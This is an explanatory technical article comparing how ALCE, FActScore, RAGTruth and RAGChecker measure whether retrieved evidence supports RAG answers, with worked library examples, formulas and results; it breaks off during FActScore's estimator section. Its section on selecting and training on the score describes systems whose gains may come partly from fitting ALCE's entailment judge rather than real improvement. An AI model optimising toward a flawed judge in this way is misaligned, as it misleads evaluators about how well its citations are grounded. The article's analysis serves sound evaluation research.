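# Measuring whether retrieved evidence supports generated text: ALCE, FActScore, RAGTruth and RAGChecker compared

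## What it means for retrieved evidence to support an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches short pieces of text, called passages, from a document collection. The system adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers the user's question. AI search engines work this way, as do many question-answering tools in law, medicine and finance.

A reader can check an answer against the retrieved passages. Models still write things that the passages contradict or do not contain, and they cite passages that do not support the sentence. ALCE, FActScore, RAGTruth and RAGChecker are widely used to measure how often this happens. They check different pieces of an answer against different texts, so their scores mean little without a definition of "support".

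### From question to answer

The name and basic design of retrieval-augmented generation come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In their system, a retriever turned the question into a vector, a list of numbers, and looked for the best matches among the vectors of 21 million hundred-word Wikipedia passages. The generator, a language model, then wrote an answer from the question and the retrieved passages.

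The generator also draws on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one standard dataset, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. An answer can therefore agree with a passage, or be correct, without having come from that passage.

Commercial systems have more stages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built one that follows the pattern now common in industry. It splits documents into passages, retrieves a shortlist, reranks it with a second model, and passes only the top-ranked passages to the generator. Some systems also instruct the generator to cite the passages it relies on.

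Support can fail at several points between retrieval and the final answer. Sometimes the passage needed never reaches the generator. When Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the useful passage referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The retriever scored it as barely relevant, and the system gave a vague answer about location and climate. In another case, the retriever found a passage stating a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to be passed to the generator.

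Sometimes the generator is given the evidence but leaves it out of the answer. When asked how a dividend reflected a company's strong results, the same system listed income and profit figures but omitted the point of the reference answer, that the dividend showed a healthy cash flow.

Misreading a passage is a different fault, in which a statement can be wrong even though every number in it appears in the passage. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage on 3D ultrasounds in pregnancy that recommends having the scan between weeks 20 and 32, and between weeks 24 and 30 for the best pictures. The model's answer was that the best pictures are taken between weeks 20 and 32.

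Finally, a model may cite a source for a claim that the source does not contain. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical research questions, includes an audit of citations that point to real papers. Two language-model judges rated 15.9% and 10.6% of these papers, respectively, as not supporting the claim they were cited for. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so the full text of some of those papers may support the claim.

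In the one system that *FAIR-RAG* (2025) examines, no single stage caused most of the errors. Retrieval failures made up 32.5% of them, and flawed answers written from the correct evidence made up 31.0%. The shares varied by task, with retrieval failures causing 47% of errors on short factual questions.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose someone asks the assistant on a town's website when the library closes on Saturdays. The retriever returns two passages. Passage 1 is last year's notice of opening hours, which lists Saturday closing as 5 pm. Passage 2 is about the library café, which opens at 9 am on Saturdays. The assistant answers that the library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays and cites passage 2. The library moved its closing time to 4 pm in January.

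The claim that the library closes at 5 pm is false, because the library now closes at 4 pm. One of the retrieved passages, passage 1, does support the claim. The answer instead cites passage 2, which doesn't support it because it is about the café. Passage 2 almost certainly didn't cause the model to write the claim either, since the café's hours give no reason to write 5 pm.

Someone who calls this answer "a hallucination" or "grounded" is answering only one of these questions, without saying which. Faithfulness usually means agreement with the retrieved passages, whether or not those passages are true. By that standard the generator worked correctly, and the error came from leaving an old notice in the collection. If the model had ignored both passages and written "4 pm" from parametric memory, its answer would have been correct but unfaithful.

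The retrieved passages can also support an answer when the passages it cites do not. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a test for this on scientific questions that scores each answer twice. A judge first checks the answer's claims against all ten retrieved documents, then against only the documents it cites. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the text is well grounded but cites the wrong documents.

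Causation, meaning that the model took its answer from the document, is the hardest to detect from the output. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from training and then found a matching document. Wallat et al. use "faithful" only for citations with a real causal link to the answer, but the term can mean something else in other papers.

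### Attributable to identified sources

Much of this literature relies on a definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a source text P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" at a level of confidence fixed beforehand. In other words, a text supports a claim if a reader who relied on that text alone would accept the claim.

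Their main example uses an encyclopedia paragraph on George Harrison, which gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The statement is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the listener can work it out from the two dates, so the statement counts as supported. Support therefore includes what follows from a text by simple reasoning.

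Support is harder to judge when a statement has to be inferred from the source. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but accepting the statement also requires knowing that those three films are the trilogy, and annotators differ in their background knowledge. The instructions tell them to be strict and to assume nothing beyond the text, which reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it.

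A second difficulty is that most sentences in an answer depend on context. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked until the reader knows who "he" is, and even "George Harrison was 25 years old" lacks a date. The AIS definition therefore applies to a full restatement of what the sentence means in context, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and a sentence with no clear restatement does not meet the definition.

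Annotators follow the same order. They first see the output without its source and judge whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at this stage because people who can see it tend to repair an unclear sentence without noticing. For outputs that pass, annotators then judge whether the source supports all of the information. Five people rate each output, and the majority decides.

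"All" is meant literally, so an output fails if even one detail is unsupported. It also fails if its wording misleads or drops important context. This gives a clear yes or no, but an answer with nine supported details and one unsupported detail gets the same verdict as an answer with ten unsupported details.

AIS also deliberately does not assess whether a statement is true, and Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as something to evaluate separately. The claim that the library closes at 5 pm therefore passes if last year's notice lists that time, even if the hours have since changed.

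### Entailment models

Having five trained annotators check each output takes time and money, so researchers often use an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, to make the comparison. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the first implies the second. For example, the documentation for *nli deberta v3 large* on the model-hosting site Hugging Face pairs the premise "A man is eating pizza" with the hypothesis "A man eats something". The model scores three labels and predicts the one with the highest score: entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis, as here), contradiction (the premise rules the hypothesis out) or neutral (it does neither). "The man has no food" would be a contradiction, and "The man is in Naples" would be neutral.

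To test support, an evaluator uses the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) explains that AIS is called AutoAIS when an entailment model replaces the human annotator. The model replaces the annotator only in the second half of the procedure. If it receives "He was 25 years old," it evaluates that sentence as written, unless an earlier step has rewritten it.

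ALCE relies on a model that its paper calls TRUE, which is also the name of an earlier study. In that study, Honovich and colleagues (2022) compared twelve automatic methods for detecting text that is inconsistent with its source. In one of their examples, a news item reports that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. Like AIS, *TRUE* considers whether text agrees with its source, regardless of whether it is factually correct. The methods tested included the researchers' own entailment model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model fine-tuned on the ANLI dataset.

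ALCE uses a model closely related to that model. According to Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, its developers trained it in a similar way, but on six other datasets instead of ANLI. It takes a line of text with the premise and hypothesis labeled, and outputs the character 1 for entailment or 0 for no entailment.

An evaluator with only two outputs gives the same label to claims the evidence contradicts and claims it doesn't address. Given the library notice as premise, "the library closes at 6 pm on Saturdays" and "the library has free parking" should both get a 0, although the notice rules out only the closing time. Some evaluators separate the two cases, a distinction that matters to lawyers. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, label 3,396 claims about New York court decisions as Supported, Refuted or Not Found.

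The judge, which decides whether the evidence supports the answer, can be a person, an entailment model or a language model with a suitable prompt. Automatic judges make mistakes. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) found that one that does well on one dataset can do no better than chance on another.

### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators have to combine their verdicts on single claims into a score, and most scores in this field are versions of precision or recall. Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct. Recall is the share of what the system should have produced that it did.

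Suppose a complete answer to a question contains six claims. A system's answer makes four claims, three of which are among the six. Its precision is 3/4, or 0.75, and its recall is 3/6, or 0.5. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. An answer with only one claim, if it is among the six, has perfect precision but a recall of 1/6, and adding many more claims tends to raise recall but lower precision.

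F1 combines them into one number, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The answer above has an F1 of 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high precision cannot make up for low recall, or vice versa. The cautious system, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6, has an F1 of only 0.29, while an ordinary average would give it 0.58.

Citation precision can mean different things in different papers. In *ProvenAI* (2026), it is the share of cited document titles that match a list of expected ones, calculated without checking whether the documents support the sentences. ALCE uses an entailment model's verdicts instead of a list. To interpret any such score, a reader needs to know what items it is a share of and what text the judge compared them with.

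### The four measures

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark with automatic metrics. ALCE supplies questions and document collections, and the system under test must retrieve passages, answer the questions and cite its sources. The citation metrics measure whether the cited passages support each sentence of the answer.

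FActScore measures the share of an answer's claims that a trusted knowledge source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) first applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. They did not design it for RAG, and its calculation does not use the passages a system retrieved.

RAGTruth is a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which human annotators marked the words that conflict with the supplied text or have no basis in it. Niu and colleagues built it to study such errors and to train and test programs that detect them.

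RAGChecker (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a diagnostic framework with its own set of 4,162 questions, each paired with a reference answer that is complete, correct and prepared in advance. Its metrics compare claims across the response, the reference answer and the retrieved passages to trace errors to the retriever or the generator.

FActScore uses its knowledge source as the standard of truth, and RAGChecker uses its reference answer, so both depend on the accuracy of the people who wrote those texts. All four measures compare finished texts, and none tests whether a retrieved passage affected the answer. *ProvenAI* tests this by removing a passage and checking whether the answer changes.

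## ALCE: checking the citations on each sentence

A citation helps a reader only if the cited passage supports the sentence. Before 2023, researchers mostly paid people to check this, often on answers from commercial search engines, which made their studies hard to repeat. Gao and colleagues built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) to make the check automatic and repeatable.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts 12 studies that used all of ALCE and notes several more that used only its citation metrics.

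### The task

ALCE takes its questions from three existing datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions that need more than one short answer. For "When did the US break away from England?", a good response gives both the declaration of independence in July 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in September 1783. QAMPARI questions have lists as answers, such as the films with Gong Li in the cast, with an average of 13 correct items per question. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and consists mostly of how and why questions, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. Human answers average 131 words on ELI5 and 65 on ASQA.

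Gao and colleagues report that they took 1,000 questions from each dataset, but *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of the ASQA set as 948.

For ASQA and QAMPARI, the system searches a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages. For ELI5, it searches 899 million passages from a filtered web crawl that excludes Reddit. Every passage is 100 words long, whereas commercial systems often cite entire web pages. Short passages are quick for a person to check, and they suited the models of 2023, which could fit only a few into a prompt.

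The system then writes an answer in which each sentence may cite up to three passages. In QAMPARI, each list item counts as a sentence. ALCE expects a citation on every sentence, even one like "I'm happy to help", because the models in the study rarely wrote sentences without information.

### Fluency and correctness

A useless answer can easily get a high citation score, because a copied passage always supports itself, whether or not it answers the question. When Gao and colleagues answered each ASQA question with the top-ranked passage, citing that same passage, both citation scores were 99.4 out of 100. When they used only the passage's first two sentences, both scores were 98.7.

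ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency. On ASQA, correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. On QAMPARI, it is the precision and recall of the list, and five correct items are enough for full recall. ELI5 has no short answers, so a language model extracts three claims from the human answer, and the entailment model checks whether the response implies them. Gao and colleagues inspected 120 of these claims and found 112 relevant and faithful to the human answer. The entailment model's results matched their own judgments 80% of the time.

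ALCE measures fluency with MAUVE, a program that compares the statistics of machine-written text with those of human text. MAUVE is sensitive to length and style, so it serves mainly as a sanity check.

The two-sentence excerpt scores only 18.9 on correctness, against 40.4 for ChatGPT. The whole passage scores 35.1, but its fluency score is only 20.8, against 66.6 for ChatGPT. On ASQA, ALCE therefore relies largely on its least dependable score, the MAUVE measure of fluency, to catch the copying of whole passages. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, leave MAUVE out of their main analysis because it is undependable. Studies that borrow only ALCE's citation metrics cannot detect this copying unless they add a check of their own.

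### Citation recall

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Write *s* for a sentence, *C* for the passages it cites, and φ(premise, hypothesis) for the entailment model's verdict, 1 for entailment and 0 for none. Then:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1

recall(*s*) = 0 otherwise

For each sentence, the program joins the cited passages, each with its title, into one premise and runs the entailment model once. It then averages the results over all sentences.

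Suppose the town library's website now has a full timetable, a notice about Saturday hours and a notice about weekday hours. The assistant writes, "The library closes at 4 pm on Saturdays and 7 pm on weekdays." If it cites both notices, recall is 1, because together they imply the whole sentence, though neither does alone. If it cites only the Saturday notice, recall is 0, the same as with no citation, and AIS also gives no credit for partial support.

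A sentence with no citation also gets a recall of 0, even if the retrieved passages support it, so recall is a narrower measure than faithfulness.

### Citation precision

A system could raise its recall by attaching as many passages as possible to each sentence. Citation precision is meant to catch the useless ones. A citation *c* counts as irrelevant to sentence *s* if two conditions both hold:

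(a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 0: the passage alone does not imply the sentence

(b) φ(the rest of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1: the other cited passages still imply it

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the response.

The recall requirement prevents a sentence's only citation from getting credit when it doesn't support the sentence. If the assistant cites only the café page for its sentence about closing times, no other passage remains to imply the sentence, so condition (b) fails and the citation is not "irrelevant". It scores 0 only because the sentence is unsupported and so fails the recall requirement.

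Condition (a) keeps redundant citations from being penalized. If the assistant cites two copies of the full timetable, both score 1, although either would be enough. Gao and colleagues intended this because careful writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. Summaries of ALCE can omit this condition. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes the test as whether a sentence stays supported when one of its sources is removed, and by that description both copies would fail.

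For a sentence with a single citation, precision and recall are always equal. The irrelevance test matters only for sentences with two or three.

It goes wrong when a passage supports part of a sentence. Suppose the assistant cites the full timetable and the Saturday notice:

1. Together they imply the sentence, so recall is 1.
2. The timetable implies the sentence alone, so that citation scores 1.
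3. The Saturday notice alone does not, because it leaves out weekdays. Condition (a) holds.
4. Without the notice, the timetable still implies the sentence. Condition (b) holds, and the notice scores 0.

Precision is 1/2, the same as if the assistant had cited the café page instead of the Saturday notice, even though the notice confirms half of the sentence. If the assistant replaces the timetable with the weekday notice, the Saturday notice scores 1, because the sentence now needs it for full support.

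Duplicate citations make the precision score less accurate. If a sentence cites two Saturday notices and one weekday notice, the program can remove either Saturday notice without losing support, so it scores both as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/3, although the sentence needs one of the Saturday notices.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the entailment model, which cannot recognise partial support. But the rule also contributes to the problem, because a flawless entailment model would give the same verdicts here. They point to an alternative rule that Nelson Liu and colleagues used with human annotators in 2023, which counts a partly supporting citation if the citations jointly support the sentence and none does so alone. This rule needs a judge that can recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when Gao's team tried it.

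### Results in 2023

In the first results, ChatGPT scored about 73% on ASQA and 50% on ELI5 when given five passages per question. Each cell below gives citation recall, then citation precision.

| System | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 73.6 / 72.5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 68.5 / 75.6 | 44.0 / 50.1 | 25.9 / 27.0 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 73.0 / 76.5 | 48.5 / 53.4 | 27.4 / 28.5 |
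| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, 5 passages | 62.9 / 61.3 | 38.3 / 37.9 | 15.1 / 15.6 |
| ChatGPT, no passages, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

Retrieval accounts for some of the difference between datasets. The top five passages contained 56.8% of the expected answers on ASQA, but only 9.6% of the expected claims on ELI5. On ELI5, a model must therefore either omit most of the expected claims or add information that its passages don't contain.

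In the last row, ChatGPT answered from parametric memory, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct on ASQA as those written from passages (38.3 against 40.4) and more correct on ELI5 (18.6 against 12.0). The citations were far worse, because the retriever had found no similar passage for many correct sentences. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same citation recall on ASQA, 27.1. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, favour adding citations afterwards, but they checked citations against a list of correct ones instead of testing entailment.

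### Agreement with human annotators

To validate the metrics, Gao and colleagues sampled 100 questions from ASQA and ELI5 and paid annotators to judge the answers from three systems. For recall, annotators said whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence. For precision, they rated each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation counted as precise if the sentence was fully supported and the citation gave at least partial support.

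ALCE measured its agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision, conventionally called "substantial" and "moderate" agreement. ALCE matched the annotators on 85.1% of recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts.

ALCE performed worst at detecting irrelevant citations. It flagged 75.6% of those that the annotators rejected, but the annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its flags. Some of the false alarms come from ALCE's rule rather than from errors by the entailment model, because the annotators accepted partial support and ALCE's test often does not.

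ALCE's average scores match human judgments much better than its individual verdicts do. For ChatGPT on ASQA, ALCE gave a recall of 75.3 and a precision of 74.4, and the annotators gave 74.7 and 76.6. For Vicuna-13B, an open model, all four ALCE scores were within two points of the human ones. This makes ALCE reasonable for comparing systems but risky for deciding which citation to delete from an answer. Vicuna was more than 20 points behind ChatGPT on both datasets, which made them easy to rank, so the validation gives little reason to trust ALCE to rank systems a point or two apart.

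### Selecting and training on the score

The third system in the human study was ChatGPT with reranking, which wrote four responses to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE citation recall. On ASQA, reranking raised recall from 75.3 to 83.9 as measured by ALCE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 as judged by the annotators, about half the gain. On ELI5 the two gains were closer, at 10.2 points as measured by ALCE and 8.9 as judged by the annotators.

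The gap arises because the entailment model makes mistakes, and picking the best of four scores favours responses whose scores those mistakes have raised. Suppose the model wrongly rejects a sentence in a fully supported response and wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence in another. The program keeps the second response. The chosen responses are better on average, but their scores overstate the improvement.

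The same concern applies to systems that train on the metric. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, with ALCE's own scores as rewards. Each sentence received a reward of 0.2 if the entailment model accepted it and a penalty of 0.2 if it didn't, with similar rewards for citations and correct content. On the same metrics, the trained model beat ChatGPT by an average of 10.6% on ELI5 and 4.0% on ASQA. *VeriCite* (2025) uses the same entailment model to verify its citations before giving an answer. Its citation F1 on ELI5 beat the best competing method by an average of 11.41% across five models. Gains like these may be partly real improvement and partly the result of fitting the entailment model, and ALCE alone cannot separate the two.

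A second judge can help check whether an improvement is genuine. Qian and colleagues used one to test a "refiner", a model that adds and removes citations without changing the text, which they had trained on citations selected by the entailment model. They rescored answers from two Llama models with GPT-3.5-turbo. The two judges gave quite different absolute scores, but responses that scored better with one also tended to score better with the other. This supports the finding that the refiner improved the citations, but doesn't confirm by how much.

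### Other definitions of citation precision

Qian and colleagues also changed the definitions. In their version, a citation is relevant if it implies the sentence alone, or if it does so in combination with other cited passages that are not enough without it. This rescues the duplicate Saturday notices, since each completes the sentence when paired with the weekday notice. It does not rescue a Saturday notice cited next to the full timetable. (Their printed formula omits the words "not enough without it". Anyone implementing the metric needs that condition, or a useless passage could pass by being paired with a sufficient one.)

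Others grade the support. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, gives each citation 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support and takes the average. Applied to the library sentence, the definitions give these precision scores, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes:

| Passages cited | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | ALCE's human annotators | *MAVIS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full timetable, Saturday notice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
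| Saturday notice, weekday notice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two Saturday notices, weekday notice | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full timetable, café page | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The graded version also produces an odd result. It scores two notices that are both necessary, and together sufficient, no higher than a timetable cited with a useless café page.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses a looser measure, the share of cited passages that contain information relevant to the statement. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a method called ALiiCE instead splits each sentence into claims and calculates recall and precision for each claim. The Saturday notice fully supports the claim about Saturdays, so placing the citation beside that claim avoids the problem of partial support.

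These choices change scores substantially. Qian and colleagues scored the same ELI5 answers, generated by Mistral-7B with the refiner, at 60.7 precision under ALCE's definition and 74.8 under their own. Changing the definition therefore added about 14 points, compared with the roughly 20 points the refiner had added by raising ALCE precision from 40.9 to 60.7. It also changed the order of the models. With the refiner, Llama-3-8B scored below Mistral-7B under ALCE's definition, at 55.4, but above it under the new one, at 76.9. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 39.5 to 72.3. Qian and colleagues report both versions because some uses need a short list of citations and others need a complete one.

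Their change to recall has a smaller effect and a less obvious drawback. They leave out any sentence that has no citation and that the retrieved passages do not support, so that a line such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects" does not lower the score. The same rule also excludes uncited sentences that state invented facts.

The definition matters most for models that cite heavily. In *ResearchQA* (2026), a separate benchmark of questions about scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers among eight models but had the lowest citation precision because it cited too much.

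### Newer models

ALCE scores have risen much less since 2023 than models' general ability. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five retrieved passages and ALCE's entailment model, and reports the F1 of citation precision and recall. The 2023 ChatGPT figures, which *FineRef* (2026) still uses as a baseline, are included for comparison.

| Model | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, citation F1 |
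|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 73.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 46.9 |

The comparison is loose because Yan and colleagues let models decline to answer, an option the 2023 set-up did not include. Prompts and passages also affect scores a great deal. Qian and colleagues got an F1 of only 52.2 on ASQA from a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo, even though they gave it passages chosen for containing the answers. They suspected that the example answers in their prompt were a poor fit for ASQA. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) used similarly chosen passages on ELI5 and measured an F1 of 59.7 for Llama-3.1-70B and 62.3 for Mixtral-8x22B. When a small specialised model replaced Llama's citations without changing the text, recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8, precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9,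 and F1 barely changed.

Missing evidence seems to explain a large part of the 2026 models' low scores. Yan and colleagues class only 207 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions as answerable from the retrieved passages. They also split the ASQA answers into single facts and compared each fact with all five passages at once. The entailment model found no support for 38.0% of GPT-5.5's facts and 40.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Some of those verdicts will be wrong. For the rest, citing different passages would not have helped, because the answer included something that none of the passages contained.

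Their own system limits what the model can add. A smaller model first identifies which statements the passages support and links each one to its sources, and GPT-5.5 or Claude then writes the answer from that plan. Citation F1 on ASQA rose to 92.3 for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 for Claude. GPT-5.5, not ALCE's entailment model, checked the planning model's training data, so the gain is unlikely to come only from fitting the planning model to ALCE's judge. But the score for correct answers fell from 66.2 to 61.4 for GPT-5.5 and from 70.5 to 65.3 for Claude.

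## FActScore: counting supported atomic facts

ALCE gives no credit to a partly supported sentence. Min and colleagues considered such all-or-nothing judgments too coarse for long answers. In their data, ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

Min and colleagues rejected two ways of scoring whole sentences. Evaluators could add a label for partial support, but people may disagree about when it applies. They could instead require support for every detail, as AIS does, but this hides large differences in how much of a text is supported. For example, two short biographies would both score 0 under the strict rule, while counting the facts separately gives 66.7% for one and 10.0% for the other.

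FActScore therefore splits a text into atomic facts, claims that each convey one piece of information. One sentence in the study names three television shows in which Ylona Garcia supposedly appeared. It splits into eight facts, and Wikipedia supports four of them, including that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show. Wikipedia does not support her appearing in the other two shows. The last two facts, that those programmes are TV shows, are irrelevant if she was not in them. The sentence scores 4/8, or 0.5. Splitting it differently would give a different score.

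### The formula and its assumptions

For a response *y*, let *A* be its list of atomic facts and *C* the knowledge source:

f(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't affect it. A biography with ten facts counts as much as one with fifty.

The formula relies on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions mostly hold there.

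When two FActScore annotators disagreed about a fact, it was usually because the fact was debatable. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "(inventor)" in its title, but its text shows that someone else had invented the metal detector decades before his patent. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself, giving both 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See.

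Equal weighting is the least realistic of the three assumptions. The claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that Garcia appeared in it, so a model can raise its score by stating easy facts.

A document collection used for RAG may fit these assumptions badly. If a town library's documents include both last year's opening hours and this year's, one document may support the claim that the library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays while the other contradicts it. The formula has no rule for this case.

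### Biographies checked by hand

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread across nationalities and levels of fame. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a search engine that writes answers from web results) each write a biography of every person. InstructGPT then split the biographies into draft facts. Annotators corrected these, merging facts in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%.

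Other annotators, all freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, then searched Wikipedia and labelled each fact Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. This work cost about $4 per biography. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

| System | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported (%) | Not-supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | No answer (%) |
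|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

These figures imply that an irrelevant fact lowers the score as much as an unsupported one. Without the irrelevant facts, PerplexityAI's score would be about 85.

Some facts are irrelevant only because they elaborate on an unsupported one, as with Garcia's TV shows. Others concern the wrong subject, such as a passage about the actor William Estes in a biography of John Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences about the wrong subject, compared with about 1% for the other two systems. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Such text can agree perfectly with the retrieved passages, so checking only whether the text is faithful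 to those passages would miss the problem.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often online to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI uses search and could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, but its score still fell by half. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning.

### Citations that carried no information

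The most important result for RAG is that PerplexityAI's cited sentences were no more likely to be supported by Wikipedia than its uncited ones. Of the sentences that Wikipedia supported, 36.0% had a citation, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported sentences.

The comparison covers one product in 2023 and records whether a sentence had a citation, not whether the cited page supported it. A cited web page may support a fact that Wikipedia does not mention. Even so, the result means that citations are no evidence of accuracy unless someone checks them.

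### What "Not-supported" includes

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's Not-supported facts to see why they had received that label. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020.

Another seven facts were missing from Wikipedia. One was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. Min and colleagues call these cases "page-level contradiction", reasoning that Wikipedia would probably mention such a fact if it were true. That inference is reasonable for an actor's notable films but weaker for another of their examples, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity.

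Five more facts were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia without the attribution. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was not on the person's own page but on another one. Of the last two, one was irrelevant and one reflected an inconsistency in Wikipedia.

Wikipedia plainly contradicted fewer than half of the sampled facts, so a low FActScore does not translate directly into a rate of false statements. A second check suggests that the gap between unsupported and false facts is small for biographies. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. They found support for only three, one of which concerned a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention. But Wikipedia covers people unusually well, and a narrower knowledge source could miss many more true facts.

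### The automatic estimator

At $4 per biography, checking every new model by hand is expensive, so Min and colleagues also built a program to estimate the score:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a retriever finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. Optionally, a second model hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates from reference text how likely that word is. The fact then counts as supported only if both models accept it.

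The second model helps when the first relies on its own assumptions. Several versions of the judge accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The second model rejected it, using a passage that describes him as a Canadian architect.

Retrieval affects the score even more. ChatGPT scored InstructGPT's facts at 82.1 without retrieved passages and 47.6 with them, compared with 42.5 from human judges.

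Min and colleagues assessed the judges by error rate and F1 score. The error rate is the gap between the estimated FActScore and the human one. The F1 score measures how well a judge finds the individual facts that annotators did not mark as supported. The table compares ChatGPT, given passages and used alone, to a small LLaMA model combined with the second model.

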